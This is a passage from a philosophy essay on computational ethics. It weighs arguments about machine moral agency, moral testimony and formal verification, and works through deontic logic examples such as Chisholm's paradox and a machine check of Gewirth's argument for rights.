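The first premise is plausible as a claim about responsibility, but Adam would be just as responsible if he had followed the advice of a wise aunt. Even if the premise is true, other people can still work out what he should do. Sparrow insists that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and that two people in Adam's position can't decide differently and be equally right. Sparrow adds, however, that a person's character and history may change which dilemma they face. If so, a program would need facts about Adam as well as about Zack. These may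 be hard to describe, but nothing in the argument shows that they couldn't be part of the input.

In support of the second premise, Sparrow points out that words can be profound when a moral exemplar speaks them and banal on a tea towel. Suppose a woman who once made the same decision about her own father tells Adam what it has been like to live with. Her life is evidence that she knows what she is talking about, and hearing about it may help him see what is at stake. But a long record of good verdicts might also show that an adviser is worth listening to. Sparrow denies that we can calculate reliability in ethics, though Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, suggests that someone who judges well on one range of questions can check an adviser's answers to those, and then trust the adviser on others. This is risky with a trained network, because the network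 may continue the pattern in a way that no human would.

Sparrow also argues that if moral truths were like scientific ones, an ethics course could be a short handout telling students to be honest, respect people and avoid needless harm. But this doesn't distinguish ethics from science, because a handout listing the laws of mechanics wouldn't teach anyone to build a bridge either.

If the argument works, it rules out machines as moral agents and as advisers with the authority of a wise friend, but it leaves room for a theory of computational ethics. Sparrow accepts that a machine could give advice as a book does, and that an explanation of expected utility, for example, is worth the same whoever gives it. Sparrow also claims that there is no body of ethical truths that could serve as training data, but this doesn't follow from the premises. If Adam's question has a right answer, then a full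 description of his situation together with that answer is one item of such data, although it is hard to know which answers are right.

### Data without meaning

*Information, Ethics, and Computers* (Stahl, 2004) argues that computers can't yet be moral agents because they don't understand the meaning of the data they process. Moral judgement needs information, which Stahl defines as data with meaning. If I push an old lady off the pavement into the street, whether I did wrong may depend on whether a mad skater was heading for her, she asked me to do it, a bird startled me, or I wanted a lorry to hit her. Countless other facts about the scene are irrelevant, and Stahl thinks no algorithm can settle in advance which facts matter. People can tell because they are part of the situation and share a language and a way of life, whereas a computer has only the data.

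To avoid a dispute about what meaning is, Stahl turned to the moral Turing test, which Colin Allen and colleagues had proposed in 2000. In Turing's test, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. The moral version restricts the conversation to morality. If interrogators can't identify the machine more often than chance, it counts as a moral agent by this criterion. Stahl thought a computer was unlikely to pass any time soon, because it would have to understand the situations under discussion.

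That prediction now looks dated. Language models fluently discuss cases like the old lady's. The high ratings for GPT-4o's advice didn't come from a moral Turing test, but they make it hard to assume that a machine would fail one. If a computer can pick out the relevant facts as well as people do, either it grasps their meaning or the task doesn't require that understanding. Either way, Stahl's argument no longer shows that computers will get moral verdicts wrong.

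Stahl conceded that the argument was about the computers of the time, and that passing the test would show only that a machine could *talk* about morality, though it might still act badly. A good moral reasoner could also fail the test. Stahl doubted that people would always pass, since observers may disagree about what is moral, and a machine might be recognized as one because it was too consistent.

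Even in 2004, the argument did not undermine a theory that people apply to cases they have already described in the relevant terms. Guarini's network, for instance, received "Jack kills Jill" as input, so it did not have to determine whether the bird was relevant.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser oppose autonomous weapons partly because they think moral judgement can't be codified. They also have an objection that would apply even if a weapon's decisions were as good as a human soldier's. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains that this objection relies on just war theory, which they read as requiring anyone who decides whether to kill to act for the right moral reasons. A machine that reliably did what morality requires would still not meet this requirement, because it wouldn't be acting for moral reasons.

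This objection depends on a distinction between right acts and morally worthy ones. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) illustrates the distinction with Kant's two shopkeepers, who both give the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Both act rightly, but only the dutiful shopkeeper's act is morally worthy, because he does it for the right reason. A theory that computes verdicts only has to identify the right act, so the objection doesn't count against it. Nor does it count against a machine that tells a soldier that the building ahead is a school, since the soldier can then hold fire because it is a school.

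Even for weapons, it is unclear how much worthiness should count. Philosophical Disquisitions compares two hypothetical attackers: a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral reasons that does so 5% of the time. In 100 attacks, the soldier would pick about fifteen more wrong targets than the machine, and his good motives would be little comfort to the victims. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) adds that real soldiers don't always act for good reasons, and argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason is preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one.

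### Whether a moral agent has to feel

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. It would give to charity, break promises and apologise, all without sympathy or guilt. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that such a being could not be a moral agent, because nothing can matter to a being that can't feel, and you can't act for a moral reason if nothing matters to you. If you ask a zombie to get off your foot because it hurts, it will move, but since it has never felt pain, it is doubtful that it is responding to the reason you gave. Its values would be "items on a list", perhaps with a number for the weight of each.

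Véliz thinks an ethical agent must have some experience of pleasure and pain, though not of every kind. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. Véliz therefore denies that anything could be what Moor calls an explicit ethical agent without having the consciousness of a full ethical agent.

Functionalists reply that a mental state's causes and effects matter, not how it feels. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, develops this reply by examining four abilities that a moral agent needs: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding them. In one example, Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would hurt nobody. To respond to the moral reason, he has to notice the injury, treat it as counting against the short route, and choose accordingly. He must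 also be ready to choose differently if the facts change. None of this obviously requires a feeling. We also don't seem to rely on our own experience to know that hurting an octopus is wrong, since we can't imagine what an octopus feels.

Véliz could answer that everyone who understands why it is wrong to hurt an octopus has felt some kind of pain. Semler admits that the case for a moral agent with no consciousness is partly speculative, because there are no examples. But Semler asks why not knowing how pain feels would prevent someone from understanding that causing it is wrong, if they knew everything else about pain, including that people want it to stop. Neither side has a decisive argument, and the answer may depend on how much we take "understanding" to require.

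Véliz also worries that if we call algorithms moral agents, the people who build and use them will escape blame for the harm they do. This is a good reason to be careful, but it isn't evidence about whether algorithms are moral agents. We can also blame two agents for one act, as we do with a hit man and his client. Véliz thinks punishing a robot would be only for show, because a robot values nothing. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will certainly make mistakes, and that useful robots should therefore be able to interpret blame and respond appropriately. Blaming such robots might be useful, but that wouldn't show that they deserved it.

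The zombie example helps the case for computing verdicts. By definition, a zombie copy of a good person says what she would say, so it gives the right verdict whenever she does. If we can imagine such a being, then feeling something is not part of giving the right verdict, though this doesn't show that a computer could do what the zombie does. Véliz expects real algorithms to do worse because they follow crude substitutes for moral reasons. An algorithm told never to make people cry, for example, would refuse to vaccinate a child. But this is again the problem of finding the right rules, and a programmer with normal feelings could make the same mistake.

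### Calculations that nobody has to understand

Nobody thinks a Turing machine that adds 3 and 4 understands addition, but its answer, 7, is still correct. Likewise, a proof is valid if each line follows from earlier ones, whether a mathematician wrote it, a student copied it or a computer generated it. Whether a moral verdict follows from a principle and the facts of a case also doesn't depend on who or what derives it. A valid argument can still have a false premise, and a machine may not be able to detect it, but a false premise undermines a person's argument just as much.

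"Reasoning" can mean a chain of steps from premises to a conclusion, or what a person does in making up her mind. A theory that computes verdicts needs only the chain of steps, so it doesn't require remorse or sentience. But a trained network may give the right verdict without any steps that a person could follow, so anyone who uses the verdict has to trust it without being able to check it as they would check a proof.

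### Taking a verdict on trust

Brian can sensibly accept a calculated figure for the cost of his mortgage without understanding compound interest. Accepting a moral verdict without understanding the reasons for it seems worse, and this is the best answer Sparrow's side has to the comparison with arithmetic. Howell imagines an app called Google Morals, which answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions, and thinks there would be something wrong with relying on it even if moral questions have objective answers and some advisers know them.

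Relying on the app would be a problem even if it were reliable and honest. Suppose you have amnesia and find out what you used to think your wife's name was. You should probably believe it again. But if you have forgotten all your values and find out that you used to think abortion was wrong, it seems odd to adopt that belief just because you once held it. You have no more reason to suspect your past self of lying about abortion than about your wife's name.

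Hills explains the oddity by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. To understand why an act is wrong, you need to be able to follow an explanation, give one in your own words and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. You usually have to acquire these abilities by practice, just as you can't learn to swim from instructions alone. A third shopkeeper gives the correct change only because someone he trusts told him it was right. He means well and does the right thing, but he isn't responding to what makes it right, so Hills denies that his act is morally worthy. Adam is in the same position. Even if the app's advice was correct, he may be unable to say why, or to tell whether a slightly better prognosis for Zack would have changed it.

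Still, taking a moral verdict on trust is sometimes the best thing to do. Hills discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it in less obvious cases. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him that a man is sexist, even when he can't see their reasons. Howell agrees that some people should defer, including young children and sociopaths, and locates the fault in the person who needs to defer rather than in the act of deferring. Philosophy, et cetera's *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) similarly argues that relying on moral testimony can be less than ideal even though ignoring it would be no better. If Adam had ten minutes to decide and good evidence that the app was more reliable than he was, it would be self-indulgent to ignore it just to make up his own mind, since Zack or the three patients might die as a result.

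This failing isn't specific to machines. Adam would have understood no more if he had phoned the panel of ethicists and done what they said without asking why. An adviser that gives reasons would help. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential. An app might ask Adam what Zack would have wanted, explain how the answer affects its advice, and let him object. He could then reach a decision he understood, and the app wouldn't need a life story to help him.

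It also matters what Adam relies on the app for. Howell sees no problem in relying on others for facts, such as whether an animal can suffer, but finds it somewhat troubling to rely on them to apply your own values, and worst to rely on them for the values themselves. Howell's example of the second is someone who asks a priest whether to lie to their parents about how well they were raised. This person already believes in honesty and in honouring their parents, and the priest acts as a "moral calculator" that works out which matters more here. A program that computes what a user's own principles imply would do a similar job, and if it showed its working, the user could learn to do some of it unaided. The table of verdicts described earlier couldn't teach this, because it lists every right answer without giving reasons.

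## The case for a theory that does not solve the general case

A program that works out what its user's own principles imply could be useful even if it handled only a few kinds of question. The main argument for building a theory of computational ethics applies this thought to the whole subject:

1. Many fields have a general problem that no procedure can solve, or that none can solve in a reasonable time, and still have useful theories of special cases.
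2. Ethics has special cases that people can specify precisely enough to compute.
3. So the failure of the general case is no reason not to build the theory.

This conclusion removes an objection to the theory but does not show that building it would be worth the effort. Specifying special cases is not enough to justify a theory, since astrologers can do that too, so the case for building it needs other reasons.

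The first premise is easy to support. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. But an equation of the form *ax* + *by* = *c* has such a solution exactly when the greatest common divisor of *a* and *b* divides *c*. So 6*x* + 9*y* = 20 has no such solution, because 3 doesn't divide 20.

### Proofs about particular programs

Software verification is a closer parallel. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it does what it should. People can still prove that a particular program is correct, often by finding a statement that stays true while the program runs. Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, one at a time. After it has added *k* of them, the total is *k*(*k* + 1)/2. This is true at the start, when *k* and the total are both 0. Adding the next number keeps it true, since *k*(*k*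 + 1)/2 + (*k* + 1) = (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)/2. The program therefore gives the right answer for every *n*, although nobody could test every *n*.

The best-known large example is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of code do what their specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and the project took about 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day for each line of code.

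Most engineers used to think that formal verification was impractical or useful only in a few niches, as Gavran recalls in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026). Language models have since greatly reduced the work it takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Even this special case is far too large to check one input at a time, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million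 digits.

The second premise is more doubtful. To specify a special case in ethics, we need a format for the inputs, a condition that the right outputs meet, and some reason to accept that condition. We also need to recognise when a situation belongs to the special case, and this can take moral judgement. Suppose a theory covers competent adults who refuse medical treatment, and a man refuses because his son has threatened him. If the input format has no place for threats, the theory will treat this as an ordinary refusal.

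Verification has a similar weakness, since the proofs about the libraries hold for a model of the processor, and an engineer has to judge whether the real processor matches it. So the weakness is a reason to have a person decide when a limited moral theory applies, but it doesn't show that such a theory never applies.

### Checking a proof and checking a verdict

The parallel with software has a more serious problem. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because a proof checker will reject any invalid proof. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so nobody has to trust the model or read the proof. Reading it can be impractical, since Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code for the Anthropic project.

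Ethics has no such checker. If a program concludes that a doctor should challenge a patient's decision, we can ask whether experts agree, but that only compares its verdict with theirs. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, add that if a machine discovered new moral truths, we would have to accept on faith that it was a better judge than we are.

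This contrast makes software look more certain than it is. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a post on a verification company's blog, explain that a checked proof shows only that its model of the software meets its specification. As proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is increasingly deciding what to specify and what to assume. Suppose someone proves that a sorting program always outputs a list in ascending order. The proof could be valid even if the program always outputs an empty list, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

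A computer can likewise check whether a moral verdict follows from a stated principle and a description of the case, but it can't check whether the principle is right.

Finding the right condition is a larger part of the problem in ethics than in software, and may be most of it. Nearly everyone accepts the short specification "the program must not crash", though meeting it may take years. If a software specification is bad, users soon complain. In ethics, the complaints that expose a bad condition are themselves moral judgements, which people may dispute. The argument from other fields therefore strongly supports a theory of what moral principles imply, but gives weaker support to a theory of which acts are right.

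A theory that does not solve the general case has more support where people already agree about particular cases. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson would let machines act only where ethicists agree on the right behaviour. People can then check the machine's behaviour against what ethicists agree on, though the ethicists can all be wrong.

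### Gaps that programming exposes

One reason to build the theory is that programming a moral principle shows where it is incomplete. The Andersons quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "AI makes Philosophy honest". In one of their examples, you have promised to clean your elderly parents' gutters today. As you are leaving, a friend phones to say that her car has broken down, and reminds you that you owe her a favour. Under Ross's theory, you have duties to keep promises, help people and return favours, and when these conflict you have to use your intuition. A programmer can't write "use your intuition" as an instruction, so programming the theory exposes a gap that a reader might miss.

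Official policies have similar gaps. Awad and colleagues discuss how hospitals allocate beds, ventilators and staff when an epidemic leaves them short of all three. The policies often leave room for discretion, so the result may depend on principles that the doctors in charge don't know they are following, that differ between doctors, and that may be inconsistent. Someone programming a robot to do the job would have to settle these questions explicitly.

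Philosophers can find gaps without a computer, and Ross knew about this one in 1930. Formosa and Ryan accept in *Making Moral Machines* that we might have made similar progress without trying to build moral machines, but they reply that this doesn't mean we would have.

A bigger worry is that a programmer who finds a gap in the theory may fill it with a number that seems reasonable, because the program won't run otherwise. Later users see a working program, and the arbitrary number looks like part of the theory. Programming a theory shows others where its gaps are only if the programmer reports such choices.

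### Whether machines can find new principles

The Andersons also argue that machines can help discover moral principles. They studied a common dilemma in which a competent adult patient refuses the treatment a doctor recommends, and the doctor can accept his decision or try to change his mind. They described each case in terms of three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to prevent harm to him, and to promote his welfare. His decision may or may not be fully autonomous. If the doctor accepts it, he may suffer no harm, some harm or great harm, and may lose no benefit, some benefit or a great benefit. This gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 kinds of case.

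The Andersons considered 18 cases in which a doctor must either accept a patient's decision or challenge it. They gave a learning program the answers for four of these, based on what they took to be a consensus among bioethicists. The program produced a principle that also gave the right answers for the other 14. According to this principle, the doctor should challenge a decision that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would let the patient come to any harm or lose a great benefit. The Andersons believe that this was implicit in the experts' judgements but that nobody had stated it before. They later used the principle in a system that advises doctors.

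People made most of the moral judgements here by choosing the duties, the levels and the correct answers. Anyone given all 18 answers could probably have found the principle by hand in an afternoon. Four answers alone leave 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384 ways to fill in the rest, so the result also depended on which kinds of rule the program favoured. The principle summarises what bioethicists think, and they may be wrong. Still, a written principle is easier to criticise than one that experts follow without noticing.

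The Andersons' plan for later work is more promising. Suppose a program gives two cases the same description, but ethicists would accept the patient's refusal of treatment in one and challenge it in the other. The Andersons conclude that either the description leaves out a relevant feature, such as a small child who depends on the second patient, or its scale is too coarse. The program can't identify the missing feature, but it can flag the two cases for the ethicists to compare. The ethicists may also have made a mistake, which the comparison might reveal. When ethicists disagree with each other, the Andersons expect the method to help resolve the disagreement or at least show exactly what it is about.

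### Formal models of moral judgement

Another argument is that formal models help us understand how people make moral judgements. Awad and colleagues complain that many theories of moral decision-making are verbal and make only rough predictions, such as that people will choose one option more often in some circumstances than in others. An algorithm has to give a definite output for each input, so experiments can more easily show that it is wrong.

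One of their examples is a model of how people judge an action by asking "What if everyone did that?" The model estimates how many people want to do something and are able to, estimates what would happen if they all did, and converts the result into a degree of moral acceptability. Suppose a visitor wants to pick a flower in a park. If three visitors a year want a flower, they can each take one without anyone noticing, but if 30,000 do, there will be none left. The model predicts that people will object more strongly in the second case, even though this visitor takes only one flower in both. It also predicts how judgements will change as the number rises from 3 to 30,000.

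Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that people's moral judgements depend on emotion, on our evolutionary past and on irrelevant features of the situation. They think ethical theories have little to do with how people reason, and that programming one into a machine therefore won't help us understand human morality. This is a good objection to anyone who hopes to learn psychology by building a robot that follows Kant's ethics. It is weaker against models that psychologists base on experiments, because these can include the effects of someone's mood or the order in which they hear the facts.

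An accurate model would still describe only what people think is right. Awad and colleagues mention a German commission on self-driving cars, set up in 2016, that prohibited the cars from using age to decide whom to save. Surveys found that the public would typically save the young over the old. A model that predicted the survey answers perfectly would not show that the commission was mistaken.

### What limit theorems teach

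We can also learn about ethics from impossibility proofs. Before Arrhenius's theorem, a philosopher who found a flaw in every known theory of population ethics could hope the next would have none. The theorem rules this out for complete rankings based on welfare, so philosophers can instead ask which assumption to give up.

To judge how much we can learn about ethics from a limit theorem, we can check whether its proof depends on anything moral. The proof about the engineer and her railway software uses a moral example, but it is about predicting programs. Arrhenius's theorem is more informative about ethics because its conditions are moral claims.

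In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen argues that moral agents need dispositions to react acceptably without calculating, because nobody has time to compute all the consequences of an action, even with perfect information. Agents can use principles to assess these reactions afterwards and try to do better next time. Allen therefore thinks of duties, consequences and dispositions as separate dimensions of a decision, none of which always comes first. A consequentialist can accept dispositions as part of a decision procedure and still keep consequences as the only criterion of rightness.

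### Computational reflective equilibrium

Awad and colleagues propose developing the theory by a method they call computational reflective equilibrium. It is a version of reflective equilibrium in which the principles are written as logic, formulas or code, and the judgements about cases come from representative samples of experts and the public. The method has two stages, formalising and evaluating, and researchers go back and revise whenever the results conflict.

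Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and several patients who need it. The researchers start by formalising a principle, such as giving the ventilator to the patient with the best chance of survival, measured as a percentage. They evaluate the rule by running it on past records, invented cases and simulations, and comparing its choices with what doctors and members of the public think is right. Nearly everyone objects when a patient with a 70% chance takes priority over one with a 69% chance, because one point seems too little to decide who lives. The researchers have to revise either the rule or this judgement. They revise the rule to count any difference of less than five points as a tie and to settle ties by lottery.

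The new rule has another problem. Ann has a 70% chance, Ben 66% and Carl 62%. Under the rule, Ann ties with Ben and Ben ties with Carl, but Ann beats Carl. If tied claims are equally strong, Carl's claim should be as strong as Ann's, so it is unclear who should enter the lottery.

Fixed bands of 60–64%, 65–69% and 70–74% would make the ties consistent, but a patient with a 70% chance would again beat one with a 69% chance. Any consistent ranking has this problem, because if one point never affected the strength of a claim, then by small steps a patient with a 5% chance would have as strong a claim as one with a 95% chance. The researchers could accept that one point sometimes decides the outcome, or they could hold a lottery weighted by each patient's chance of survival, so that one point makes only a slight difference.

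The example shows how the method can improve a principle that seemed clear, and how much the result depends on whose judgements the researchers use. Where the public and experts disagree, Awad and colleagues suggest giving the public more information, since most people don't know, for instance, how painful and inconvenient kidney dialysis is. Another suggestion is to estimate what people would think if they were free of ignorance, confusion and bias. But somebody has to decide what counts as bias, as in Ku's program.

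The process may never end, and two teams with different starting points may reach different results. A set of judgements can also be consistent but wrong. Awad and colleagues admit that they have yet to work out the practical steps, and that the researchers likely to dominate the field come mostly from rich Western countries. The method is good at finding conflicts between principles and judgements, but people still have to decide how to resolve them.

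### The proposed moratorium

A more practical argument for the theory is that machines already make choices with moral consequences. Allen's examples are programs that approve credit card payments or allocate hospital resources, and automatic sentries on national borders. Most machines that make harmful choices have no means of taking the harm into account. Allen doesn't think it matters for this purpose whether machines "really" make decisions.

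Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that being in a morally charged situation is different from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, but we train it to be safe and don't expect it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, helps with life-and-death decisions, but a human operator makes them. When a machine is dangerous, we usually add a safety feature, such as the guard on a lawnmower, or restrict where people can use it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry that calling a robot "moral" encourages people to believe it cares about them.

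"Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents" examines seven reasons for building machines that reason morally, including public trust and the prevention of harm, and finds them all inadequate. It therefore calls for a moratorium on the commercialisation of robots said to have ethical reasoning skills.

Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but argue that safety isn't enough for every machine. A robot that will never push you into a river may still do nothing when you fall in. A robot nurse with too little medicine has to weigh one patient's safety against another's. A care robot designed only for safety may ignore a patient's right to refuse a pill.

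They also doubt that we can always restrict where machines operate. A dishwasher is safer than a humanoid robot at the sink because it works inside a box. But self-driving cars might save many lives on ordinary roads, and even on closed roads one car could break down in front of another.

The two sides disagree about a car that won't start if the driver has been drinking. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has had a few drinks and needs the car to escape a violent partner, to show how hard it is to say what counts as misuse. Formosa and Ryan answer that a car with a fixed rule can't respond to the danger she is in, but a more sophisticated one might.

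Formosa and Ryan are right that some machines need a way to choose between conflicting values, but the machine doesn't necessarily have to do the moral reasoning. The designer of a care robot could decide in advance that it will call a nurse after a patient misses two doses. To choose that rule, the designer has to weigh the patient's autonomy against the risk of harm, and needs to know what the rule implies for the patients the robot will meet. Computational ethics could help the designer work out those implications even if nobody ever sells a robot that reasons about ethics.

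The moratorium would therefore not stop work on the theory. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that one of its purposes is to give academics time to study the issues while protecting the public. A later paper, *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, similarly warns against using such agents too early for practical and economic purposes, but is charitable to the aim of understanding and improving human moral deliberation.

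### What formalising may leave out

Some objections apply to the theory as well as to machines. Suppose a woman wonders whether to forgive her brother, who stole from their mother. A formal model might assign values to a restored friendship and to the risk of another theft, and recommend the option with the higher expected value. A critic could say that she wasn't asking which option has the higher expected value. On this view, formalising a moral problem removes whatever made people care about it, and choosing a formalism amounts to choosing the answer.

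The theory of computation began by replacing an informal idea with a formal one. Few people think Turing's definition failed to capture the informal idea, partly because other definitions turned out to be equivalent. Formal versions of moral ideas don't converge like this, as the competing theories of population ethics show, so anyone who formalises a moral idea has to show that the model captures what matters. One test is to change a fact that seems morally important and see whether the output changes. If the brother's remorse makes no difference to the model's recommendation, the model has probably left out something essential.

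In the ventilator example, people's judgements about cases counted against the first rule, and the researchers changed it. So the objection that a formalism determines its own answer, which is fair if nothing outside the formalism can count against it, does not apply here.

A theory can also draw attention to whatever is easiest to formalise. Awad and colleagues warn that their approach may lead people to ignore or abandon ethical concepts that "prove difficult or impossible to formalize". For example, a hospital can put a chance of survival in a table more easily than a dying man's wish to be at home with his family. As it gets better at calculating chances of survival, it may pay less attention to such wishes. Awad and colleagues reply that they want computational ethics to work alongside other research, not replace it. That is a sensible aim, but it doesn't ensure that the other research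 will get the same attention or money.

A related danger is that people may trust a computed verdict too much. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite the philosopher Judith Simon's observation that people often trust algorithms without knowing how they work. A verdict with a number attached may seem more reliable than a friend's opinion, even if the number comes from somebody's guess. Formal methods do make it possible to reveal the guess. If a program displays its weights, users can change them and see whether the verdict changes, though many won't.

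People might also lose moral skills if they left moral decisions to machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins take this worry from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, and point out that Aristotle thought a good life requires moral understanding gained through practice. Formosa and Ryan think the risk is a reason for care, but that a machine in a laboratory does not pose it. They add that if machines became much better moral judges than people, it would be perverse to refuse their help just to keep making worse choices ourselves. We could still practise our skills with other people, with literature and in virtual environments.

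Neither side has data on how much skill people would lose, and practice in a video game may not prepare anyone for a decision about a real patient. The loss probably also depends on how people use the theory. The researchers who revise the ventilator rule get plenty of practice in moral reasoning because they have to keep asking which differences between patients matter, while a doctor who only reads the result off a screen gets very little.

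## Questions about what moral principles imply

A limited theory of computational ethics can begin with conditional questions, which don't require settling which moral principles are true. For example, does a given set of principles contain a contradiction? If the principles are all true, ought the care robot to tell the daughter? Answering these questions can take a lot of computation, because testing whether one duty follows from others is PSPACE-complete in several basic logics. But the examples philosophers argue about are usually small.

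### A logic for "ought" and "may"

Ordinary propositional logic treats "Jones ought to go" as a single unit with no connection to "Jones goes". Deontic logic adds an operator O for "it ought to be the case that". If *g* stands for "Jones goes", then O*g* means that Jones ought to go. Jones may go if it isn't the case that he ought not to, so we can write "Jones may go" as ¬O¬*g* without adding another operator.

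In standard deontic logic, what ought to be the case is whatever is true in every morally acceptable world. So if *p* ought to be true, and it ought to be that if *p* then *q*, then *q* ought to be true. And *p* and not-*p* can't both be obligatory, because at least one world is acceptable and they can't both be true in it.

Conditional duties cause more trouble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, Ernst Mally was the first to attempt a single account of plain and conditional oughts. His 1926 system had the embarrassing consequence that whatever ought to be the case is the case.

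### Jones and his neighbours

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

These sentences seem consistent, since people often let their neighbours down like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives the most natural translation of the sentences into standard deontic logic, where *t* stands for "Jones tells them he is coming".

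| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O*g* | sentence 1 |
| 2 | O(*g* → *t*) | sentence 2 |
| 3 | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | sentence 3 |
| 4 | ¬*g* | sentence 4 |
| 5 | O*t* | lines 1 and 2 |
| 6 | O¬*t* | lines 3 and 4 |

Jones ought to tell them and ought not to tell them, which standard deontic logic rules out. A program that accepted both conclusions could then derive that Jones ought to burn his neighbours' house down, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. This is also a practical problem. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) reviews "governors", modules that approve or block a machine's plans according to fixed rules, and reports that even simple contradictions made it hard to guarantee what the machine would do.

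The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why the obvious fixes fail. If we allow duties to conflict, *t* and ¬*t* must both be true in every acceptable world, so there are no acceptable worlds and everything counts as obligatory. If we write the second sentence as *g* → O*t*, to match the third, it follows from the fact that Jones doesn't go, because logic counts a conditional as true when its "if" part is false. If we instead write the third as O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), to match the second, it follows from the first. Chisholm's original sentences don't seem to follow from one another in these ways.

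A better repair uses a new operator for conditional duties. O(*q*/*p*) means that *q* ought to be true given *p*, and it holds if *q* is true in all the best worlds where *p* is true. Suppose we rank what Jones might do from best to worst:

1. He goes and tells them.
2. He goes without telling them.
3. He stays at home and tells them nothing.
4. He stays at home and tells them he is coming.

In the best world of all, Jones goes, so he ought to go. In the best world where he goes, he tells his neighbours, so O(*t*/*g*) holds. In the best world where he stays at home, he doesn't tell them, so O(¬*t*/¬*g*) holds. All four of Chisholm's sentences can therefore be true together. It still follows that Jones ought to tell his neighbours, but not that he ought not to, because his staying at home no longer turns a conditional duty into an unconditional one.

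Under this solution, Jones can't use the third sentence, which was presumably meant to tell him what to do if he isn't going. But if the mere fact that someone will do wrong turned conditional duties into unconditional ones, we would get absurd results. For example, if Doe is going to kill his mother, he ought to kill her gently. The fact that he will kill her shouldn't give him an unconditional duty to kill her gently, because he could simply not kill her.

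One compromise is to draw the conclusion only when the "if" part is settled, for example because Jones has missed the last bus. *On Chisholm's paradox* states the underlying idea that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can still reach. The duty to tell the neighbours must then lapse, or the contradiction will return. José Carmo and Andrew Jones avoid the contradiction by distinguishing two kinds of ought. Ideally, the Jones in the example ought to go and tell them, but given what he has decided, he actually ought to keep quiet. An objection in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which of the two is supposed to guide him.

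Chisholm's sentences therefore contradict each other only under some translations. When a program reports a contradiction in someone's principles, the fault may be in the principles or in the program's logic, and a person has to work out which.

### Checking Gewirth's argument for rights

Deontic logic can also help check long arguments. A proof assistant is a program in which a user states a theorem and its proof in a formal language. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that in the proof assistant Lean, a small trusted part called the kernel checks the finished proof. The proof assistant Isabelle also has a tool that searches for models, which are small imaginary situations that make a given set of sentences true. If the tool finds a model of the premises, they are consistent. If it finds one in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, the argument is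 invalid.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, used Isabelle to examine an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth claimed that anyone who acts for a purpose must, to avoid self-contradiction, accept that everyone who does so has certain rights. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. The main steps are:

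1. I act for some purpose that I have chosen.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being to achieve it.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. So everyone who acts for purposes has a right to freedom and well-being.

The formal proof, which an ordinary laptop can check in under a second, shows that the conclusion follows from the axioms. The axioms are consistent, because Isabelle found a model of them with one individual and two possible worlds. However, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add some axioms that Gewirth had not stated.

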